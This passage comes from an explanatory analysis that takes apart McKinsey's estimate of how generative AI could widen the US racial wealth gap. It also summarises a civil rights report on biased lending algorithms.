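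2. About 30% of the US amount becomes household wealth, which McKinsey puts at nearly $500 billion.
3. If Black households gained as much as the average household, they would receive about $70 billion.
4. If they received only their current share of the country's wealth, they would get $27 billion.
5. The difference is $43 billion.

With about 20 million Black households, the shortfall is roughly $2,100 per household per year. A Black household gains about 38 cents for each dollar that an average household gains, which is the ratio of $27 billion to $70 billion. McKinsey writes that Black Americans capture about 38 cents of every dollar of new household wealth, but that cannot be literally true, since 38% of $500 billion would be $190 billion.

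The forecast doesn't model the mechanism examined here, because its calculation doesn't include biased data, inaccurate software, departing users or feedback. It would give the same $43 billion if AI worked perfectly for everyone, or if any other invention added $500 billion to household wealth. It also assumes the result that people cite it to support, because it holds the Black share of new wealth at today's level until 2045. If that share rose from 5.4% to 10%, the shortfall would fall to $20 billion.

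The calculation also doesn't estimate what any intervention would achieve. McKinsey assumed that existing patterns would continue, but they could change for many reasons, including changes in wages, house prices or inheritance. Some later accounts overstate the claim further. The Amsterdam News wrote that the gap could grow by $43 billion each year over the next two decades, whereas McKinsey's figure is the annual amount reached by 2045.

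The report by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights addresses the mechanism more directly, although its summary offers no comparable forecast. It draws on published studies and interviews to argue that systems trained on records of unequal housing, lending and employment will reproduce those inequalities on a large scale. By refusing a loan, such a system could keep a family from buying a home and leave it with a weaker financial record when it next applies. This feedback loop would operate through people's wealth and could continue even if the software understood every applicant perfectly.
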